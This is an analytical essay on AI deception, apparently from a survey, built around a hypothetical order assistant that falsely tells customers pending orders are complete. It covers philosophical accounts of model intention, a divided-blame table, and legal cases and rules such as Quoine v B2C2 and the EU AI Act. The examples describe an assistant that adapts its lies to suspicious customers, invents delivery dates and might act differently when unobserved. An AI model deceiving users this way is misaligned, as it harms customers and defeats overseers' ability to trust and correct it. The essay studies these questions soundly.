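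A lie in a single reply needs no persistence, so Birch's objection does not affect the first false "complete". The objection matters when the customer writes back questioning the answer. Suppose the service sends her message to a second, smaller model that does not consult the database. This model may treat the earlier reply as true and defend it. The customer would then receive a lie followed by an honest mistake, both apparently from the same assistant, and an investigator would need to know which model wrote each message.

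Keeling and Street's more fundamental response is that the character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each try to predict the other, and was never inside any one model. Following Dennett, they say that a system has mental states if ascribing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly, and if lower-level descriptions do this less well. They give the example of two people playing Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard. Ascribing beliefs to the characters helps to predict the game, but ascribing beliefs to the players predicts it better, so the characters do not count as additional minds. In the film *Cast Away*, the stranded Chuck talks to a volleyball he calls Wilson, but nobody needs to ascribe a mind to the ball to predict what happens. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that the characters in conversations with language models do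 pass this test, though they do not try to prove that the underlying theory of mental states is correct.

By this standard, the fixed-rule assistant resembles Wilson. "It always says complete" predicts every reply more simply than thinking of it as a kind person who wants to calm the customer down, as she may do. The context-reading assistant says different things to customers who trust it, doubt it or already know the truth, and it is easiest to predict by assuming that it wants them to believe their orders are complete. The standard therefore separates the two assistants just as the behavioural test does.

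The same conversation may be described as involving different characters. If an operator has told the model to mislead customers, the customer thinks she is talking to a friendly clerk who sincerely believes her order is complete, while someone who has read the prompt would describe an agent pretending to be that clerk. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends describing chatbots in terms of role-play because it lets people use words such as "knows" without ascribing human traits that a chatbot lacks. However, someone playing a role can still deceive. A thief dressed as a bank inspector deceives the people who let him in, whereas an actor who says something false on stage deceives nobody because the audience knows it is watching a play.

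The thief has his own aim behind the role, but a language model may not. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) treats the underlying model as a simulator that can play a distribution of characters at once, so there may be no single performer with a purpose. If so, the intention can only belong to a character. Keeling and Street's standard then favours interpreting that character as a pretender rather than a friendly clerk, because only a pretender's aims explain why the assistant invents a delivery date when the customer becomes suspicious.

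Philosophers disagree about whether any of these candidates can have real intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of mental representation. They are more tentative about whether models' behaviour is stable enough to be explained by goals, the question that matters most for intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that give words their literal meaning. If they are right, the assistant did not strictly state that the order was complete, so it could not have lied. It might still have deceived her, as a burglar deceives the neighbours by leaving the lights on to make a house look occupied.

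Shanahan takes a position between these. He is wary of saying that simple chatbots have beliefs, but thinks such language becomes more literally justified as systems gain ways to consult the world outside the conversation. To a degree, he says the same of goals and intentions. The order assistant can read a database, so there is a better case for saying that it has a belief about the order than for saying so of a chatbot that only continues text. The case for saying that it has an intention depends on whether it uses that information to influence what the customer believes.

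### Deception without a deceiver

One way to avoid these disputes is to define deception without intention. *AI Deception*, whose functional definition requires a false belief that benefits the system, still tries to separate deception from error. A model that cannot look up references may invent one, which is an error. The invented reference may impress a user and earn a good rating, but this could be a lucky accident. For a false output to count as deception, three things have to be true:

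1. The output becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system.
2. It recurs in similar contexts.
3. Controlled interventions show that it changes the receiver's beliefs and actions in a way that produces the benefit.

The survey uses the third condition to distinguish deception from bullshit, which it treats as indifference to the truth with only incidental benefits. The distinction also affects the remedy. Developers can reduce errors by using better data and calibrating the model so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. The survey recommends adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance to counter deception.

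The order assistant whose raters liked its cheerful style shows how important the third condition is. To find out whether customers' false beliefs produced its high ratings, an investigator would have to guarantee that customers held those beliefs, which is the test for policy-level intention. A functional definition strict enough to exclude lucky errors therefore comes close to requiring policy-level intention, even if it doesn't use the word "intention".

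The definition also leaves open who the deceiver is. It requires that the "signaler" benefit, but a deployed order assistant receives no score, and the shop benefits when fewer customers cancel. Before applying the definition, an investigator has to decide whether the signaler is the assistant instance alone or the shop and its assistant together.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), Christian Tarsney counts a statement by an AI system as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those of someone with the relevant information and time to think. This definition requires neither an intention nor a benefit. The customer would believe that her order was pending if she could see the database, so the reply is deceptive whatever produced it. The definition also covers the game character that misled players with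 true statements, since the players would have reached different conclusions if they had known about the false profile.

A drawback of Tarsney's account is that honest error can count as deception too. Suppose the warehouse forgot to update the database, and an honest assistant repeats what it reads there. Its reply leads the customer away from what she would believe with the right information, just as a lie would. Tarsney accepts stricter standards for AI systems than for people, and there is a good case for this. A customer cannot examine a network for intentions, and a false answer does her the same harm whether or not anyone meant it. His proposals follow from this concern with the audience and include demanding transparency about AI-generated content and using defensive systems to add context to AI-generated statements.

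Tarsney's account does not distinguish an assistant that relied on a wrong database from one that was trying to reassure people, but a developer still needs that distinction. Correcting the database will also correct the first assistant, while more accurate information could help the second reassure people more effectively. Tarsney's account is therefore well suited to deciding which statements to label or correct, but predicting what the system will say next also requires knowing why it made them.

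### A divided verdict

Each candidate so far has some of the elements of deception. In a divided verdict, we identify separately who intended the false belief, who could have prevented it, and who had the information that showed the claim to be false, rather than choosing one deceiver.

People can divide deception among themselves in the same way. Suppose a car company's engineers know that its brakes sometimes fail but don't tell the advertising team, which writes in good faith that the brakes are reliable. The managers set sales targets and never ask about the brakes. Buyers end up with a false belief, but no one person both knew the truth and intended to hide it. We may still want to say that the company deceived them, and accounts of collective agency such as Jørgensen and colleagues' allow for this if the company's joint actions are goal-directed. But fixing the problem requires knowing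 who did what, because warning the advertising team and changing the sales targets are different remedies.

The table shows how the divided verdict applies to three versions of the order assistant. In the third, the operator tells an honestly trained model to say that pending orders are complete.

| | Fixed rule | Context-reading model | Model prompted to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who intended the false belief?** | The training process | The training process and the instance | The operator and the instance |
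| **Who had the information that the claim was false?** | The instance received it, but did not use it | The instance | The instance, and the operator in general terms |
| **What did the developer contribute?** | Ratings as the target | Ratings as the target | A model that obeys such prompts |
| **Who deceived the customer?** | Nobody in the traditional sense | The instance | The operator, through the instance, and the instance itself |
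| **What is the main remedy?** | Retrain it on replies checked against the database | Retrain it, then test it where it cannot tell that anyone is checking | Remove the prompt, and train the model to refuse similar ones |

These verdicts are based on the assumption that the developer chose ratings because they were cheap. If she chose them for the false beliefs they produce, she also deceived the customer, and the first remedy is to take the choice of objective away from her. The verdicts on the instances also depend on treating a functional form of intention as enough for deception. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can intend anything would conclude that the instance never deceives, and that nobody does in the second column.

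The context-reading assistant meets the traditional condition about belief more clearly than the fixed-rule assistant does. It tells the customer the order's true status when a lie would gain nothing, so it must have registered that status. The fixed-rule assistant's behaviour doesn't show whether it has.

In the last column, the operator's intention is clear because the prompt asks for a falsehood. It would be less clear if the prompt said only "prevent cancellations". If the operator expected the assistant to offer discounts, the operator did not intend to create false beliefs and is in much the same position as the developer who chose ratings to save money. If the operator expected it to hide delays, the operator still intended to deceive, despite the vague wording.

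Dividing the verdict doesn't have to let everyone escape blame. The training process can't be held responsible for anything, but a developer can be responsible for false replies she didn't intend. On Hilbert's account, she is responsible if she could foresee them. She would then have to compensate the customer in the first column as well as the second, even if she showed that the intention belonged to the training process or the instance.

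The verdict also affects how the shop finds the customers it has to contact. With the fixed rule, the shop can list everyone who asked about a pending order, because they all received the same false reply. The context-reading model gave some customers true replies, so the shop would have to read the conversations. If a prompt caused the false replies, the shop needs to know when someone added it and which customers used the assistant after that.

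A shop that cannot yet tell which assistant it has can start by comparing each reply with the database before sending it, as a no-deceiver account recommends. This would stop the fixed-rule assistant from telling customers that pending orders are complete. The other two might get past the check with a true but misleading remark, such as "most orders placed that day have already gone out", so the shop would also have to find out what they are trying to make customers believe.

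## Where do courts and regulators locate the intent behind an AI system's output?

A judge deciding whether a contract is valid has to identify a person or company whose knowledge or purpose counts, and the time at which it counts. She cannot divide the verdict among a developer, a training process and an instance. Some legal rules avoid this problem by not requiring intent. When a rule does require it, a court may look at why someone set the system up as they did, or at what the system did in particular circumstances.

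### The trades in Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns trades that computer programs made without anyone watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it, which keep a market active. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders, and the offers on the exchange ran down over the next six days. This triggered a safeguard for customers who had borrowed ether (ETH). Quoine's software bought ether for two of them with bitcoin (BTC) at the best price available.

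B2C2, a trading firm, used software that normally based its prices on the 20 best offers on Quoine's exchange. When there were too few offers, the software used a fallback price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH, about 250 times the market rate. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of the software, had chosen this price in advance. Thirteen trades went through at or just below it, and B2C2 received about 3,093 BTC for 309 ETH. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

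Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. If the other party didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

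The majority looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's program was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what he had programmed it to do. The majority therefore asked whether he had written it knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. He did not have to foresee the particular mistake. Quoine could also have relied on knowledge acquired later, if Boonen or anyone else running the program had learned of such a mistake before the trades and left the program on to profit from it.

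Quoine could not show any of this. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. The judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how reliable the exchange was, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

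The majority's question resembles the policy-level test because it concerns why someone chose this rule over another. On the judge's findings, Boonen would have had little reason to choose such an extreme price if he had been certain that the software would keep running and that B2C2 would be safe from bad trades. A windfall from other people's mistakes was a possible effect of the rule but not his main reason for choosing it.

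### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that this approach made relief almost impossible, because Boonen would have had to believe in advance that a trade at his price could result only from a mistake. When a human trader receives an absurd offer, a court considers what she knew about the market that day, and Mance saw no reason to ignore the market just because the parties had used computers. He proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades, given the circumstances.

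At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance concluded that Boonen had recognised the error almost immediately and that it was unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the bitcoin. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades. If anything, they said, his reaction suggested that he had not planned for such a breakdown.

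The majority and Mance each called the other's test artificial. The majority pointed out that the parties had agreed to let algorithms trade for them and had not negotiated for a chance to review the results. Mance thought it stranger to judge a contract by what a programmer had in mind many months earlier.

Mance's test applies to a particular trade rather than the rule behind it. The court imagines an informed person in the program's place instead of ascribing an intention to the program. The test works well for deciding whether to undo a trade, but it can't establish deception, because a reasonable trader could see that something had gone wrong without knowing whether anyone had meant it to.

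### A rule that nobody wrote

The majority relied on two facts about B2C2's program: it gave the same output for the same input, and a person had written its rules. Only the second fact makes the programmer's state of mind relevant. If she had written a rule that included a coin flip, her reasons would still explain the rule even though its output varied. A language model that always outputs its most probable reply can be deterministic without a person having written its rules.

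*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers how the Singapore doctrine should apply to AI. It divides systems into deterministic ones, which it describes as applying pre-programmed rules, and non-deterministic ones. A frozen network does not fit neatly into either group. The order assistant may give every customer the same reply, but tracing that reply back leads to weights and then to ratings, not to a person who decided what to tell customers with pending orders.

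The trial judge in Quoine anticipated some of this difficulty. He limited his approach to deterministic programs and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Much of the majority's approach could still apply to the order assistant's developer. If she read complaints about false replies and left the assistant running to profit from those replies, she would have the relevant knowledge even though she had not written the rule. Refusing to look at test results would not help her, because the Singapore Court of Appeal treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

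A court would find it harder to deal with a developer who honestly never noticed the false replies. It could ask Boonen why he chose 10 BTC, but her reasons for choosing ratings might have nothing to do with what customers believed. The court might find that she should have known about the false replies, but on the majority's approach it would also need to find that she had behaved unconscionably.

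Mance's test can be applied even if nobody wrote the assistant's statement. Suppose the customer pays the shop for a non-refundable delivery slot because the assistant told her that her order was complete. Anyone at the shop who looked at the database and the conversation would see that she had made a mistake, however the assistant came to mislead her.

### Whose purpose counts under the EU's AI Act?

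European legislators wrote a rule on deception specifically for AI. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter II* contains Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits anyone from selling, supplying or using certain manipulative AI systems. Leaving aside subliminal techniques, the ban applies if:

1. The system deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. It does so "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
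3. This causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

"Purposefully" describes the techniques, which the system deploys. The wording therefore leaves open whether the purpose must belong to the provider that supplied the system, the deployer that uses it, or the system itself. "Purposefully" may also apply only to "manipulative" and not to "deceptive", in which case a deceptive technique does not need a purpose.

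The phrase "the objective, or the effect" concerns the distortion of behaviour, so a regulator would not have to prove that anyone aimed to distort a customer's decision if the system did distort it. However, if "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques, the regulator would still have to show that the technique was purposeful.

Two definitions elsewhere in the Act suggest that the purpose need not be the provider's. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that a provider intends, but Article 5(1)(a) does not use that term. The Act also defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so a system can have an objective that nobody wrote down. A regulator could argue that training on ratings gave the order assistant an implicit objective of making customers believe their orders were complete. The retraining test would then be relevant evidence. A court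 might instead decide that only people and companies can act purposefully.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, emphasize what providers can foresee. Providers must not supply systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited way. For example, if a general-purpose chatbot may use manipulative and deceptive techniques, the Commission expects its provider to take feasible and proportionate precautions before release, such as safer design, technical safeguards and restrictions on use.

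Providers have this responsibility even if they do not want to mislead anyone. A developer who chose ratings because they were cheap could still be expected to prevent the false replies those ratings were likely to produce. The Commission also expects deployers not to use systems in prohibited ways or bypass the provider's safeguards, which would cover an operator that prompts an honestly trained model to deceive customers. A recital to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, adds that neither the provider nor the deployer has to intend the significant harm.

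The European Commission, whose guidelines do not bind courts, nevertheless wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The requirement of significant harm would also exclude most versions of the order example. A customer who waits an extra week for a kettle has not suffered significant harm, but one who does not look for another supply of her medicine might have.

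### Rules that do not require intent

Under US consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can show that a practice is deceptive without proving that the company intended to mislead anyone, so it does not have to decide whose purpose counts. The FTC treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices or actions. A false "complete" could meet this standard if it stopped customers from cancelling, whether the assistant followed a fixed rule or adapted to each customer.

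Product liability also concerns the product rather than anyone's wish to cause harm. In many US states, a person claiming a design defect has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. This resembles choosing a reference set for the policy-level test, since an assistant trained on replies checked against the database would be an obvious alternative to one trained on ratings. But the court would compare the avoidable risk each design creates, while the test for intention compares the reasons for choosing each.

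In recent US cases, focusing on design choices has become a way around two defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Hilbert describes how the judge in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a case about social media rather than chatbots, separated decisions about publishing users' content from design decisions, such as offering beauty filters and maximising engagement, which Section 230 did not protect. A jury later found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Any one of the three would suffice, so the finding does not establish that the companies deceived anyone.

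In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 the judge let the case continue and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She did not decide whose message, if anyone's, the words expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a final answer.

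A company that claims First Amendment protection for a chatbot's replies may find it harder to argue that it had nothing to do with them. Hilbert cites Austin and Levy's argument that people can claim something as their speech only if they know what they have said. A programmer knows what a simple deterministic program will output, but an engineer who trains a language model does not know what it will tell each user. Quoine is difficult to apply to a trained model because the output lacks an author, and on this argument that lack would also weaken the developer's claim that the model speaks for her. The opposing view is that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information and the company's right to make editorial choices.

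Another route is agency law, which makes an employer answerable for what an agent does within its delegated authority and so could make the shop responsible for its assistant's replies. Hilbert notes that it is unclear how far this would extend to the company that trained the model, although that company's choices may have had more influence on the replies.

### Offences that require intent

Intent is part of what makes fraud wrong, so a careless false statement may justify compensation but is not fraud. Ashton and Franklin discuss a proposal to focus on negligence, which depends on what a reasonable actor would have done and not on anyone's state of mind. They object that this would make some laws unenforceable, including many that concern deception.

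Criminal law treats a model as a tool, so it can deal with an operator who tells the model to lie. It has more difficulty when a system learns, without being told to, to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. Ashton, following Abbott and Sarch, calls this a "hard AI crime" and warns that it may leave nobody criminally responsible. Prosecutors could not simply treat the developer as an accomplice, because accomplice liability generally requires another person to have committed the crime, and the law does not recognise an AI system as a person.

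A developer might still be responsible because of what she knew. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have adapted, a person causes a result purposely if it is her "conscious object", and knowingly if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. Suppose the order assistant's developer knows that it calls every order complete, but she does not want anyone to be misled. With one order in five pending, the probability that the next customer will receive a false reply is 20%, but the probability that at least one of the next 20 customers will is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

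Whether the developer acts knowingly therefore depends on whether her conduct is a single reply or the release of the policy. If it is the release, knowledge is easy to show, perhaps too easy. A construction company may be almost certain that one of its workers will eventually die in an accident, but few people would say that it knowingly kills him. The developer has less of an excuse, because the database shows which orders are pending and she could stop the false replies to those customers.

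The fixed-rule assistant also resembles a person who acts without awareness. People have avoided conviction for acts committed in their sleep through the defence of automatism. Ashton and Franklin consider whether a model-free agent might similarly be incapable of acting intentionally. They compare this with provocation, which involves a fast, unreflective reaction but usually reduces a person's guilt without removing it. Speed and lack of reflection therefore do not by themselves rule out intent in law.

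### What jurors might make of a machine

English judges rarely define intent for juries. In a 1985 murder case, Lord Bridge advised judges not to elaborate on its meaning and to rely on the jury's good sense. Jurors' everyday idea of intention can therefore affect a verdict, and people seem willing to apply that idea to machines.

In 2021, the philosopher Markus Kneer compared how people judge robots and humans who deceive someone. People were willing to attribute deceptive intentions to the robot, and were about as willing to call its false statement a lie as a human's. According to Ashton and Franklin, Kneer's account of the everyday concept of deception requires an agent to present something false as fact, know it is false, and intend the listener to believe it. They consider the intention requirement the problematic one for an algorithm. In their own experiments, they found only small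 differences in how people attributed intent to algorithms and to humans.

These results show how people use the word, but not whether a particular system has the intention. A juror who read only the customer's conversation could not tell the fixed-rule assistant from the context-reading one. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head to see his intent and had to infer it from what he did and said. An expert can look inside a network, but may not find anything recognisable as an intention. The expert could also run the same model again with the customer's belief guaranteed and show the jury whether the reply changes, which is evidence rarely available for a human defendant.
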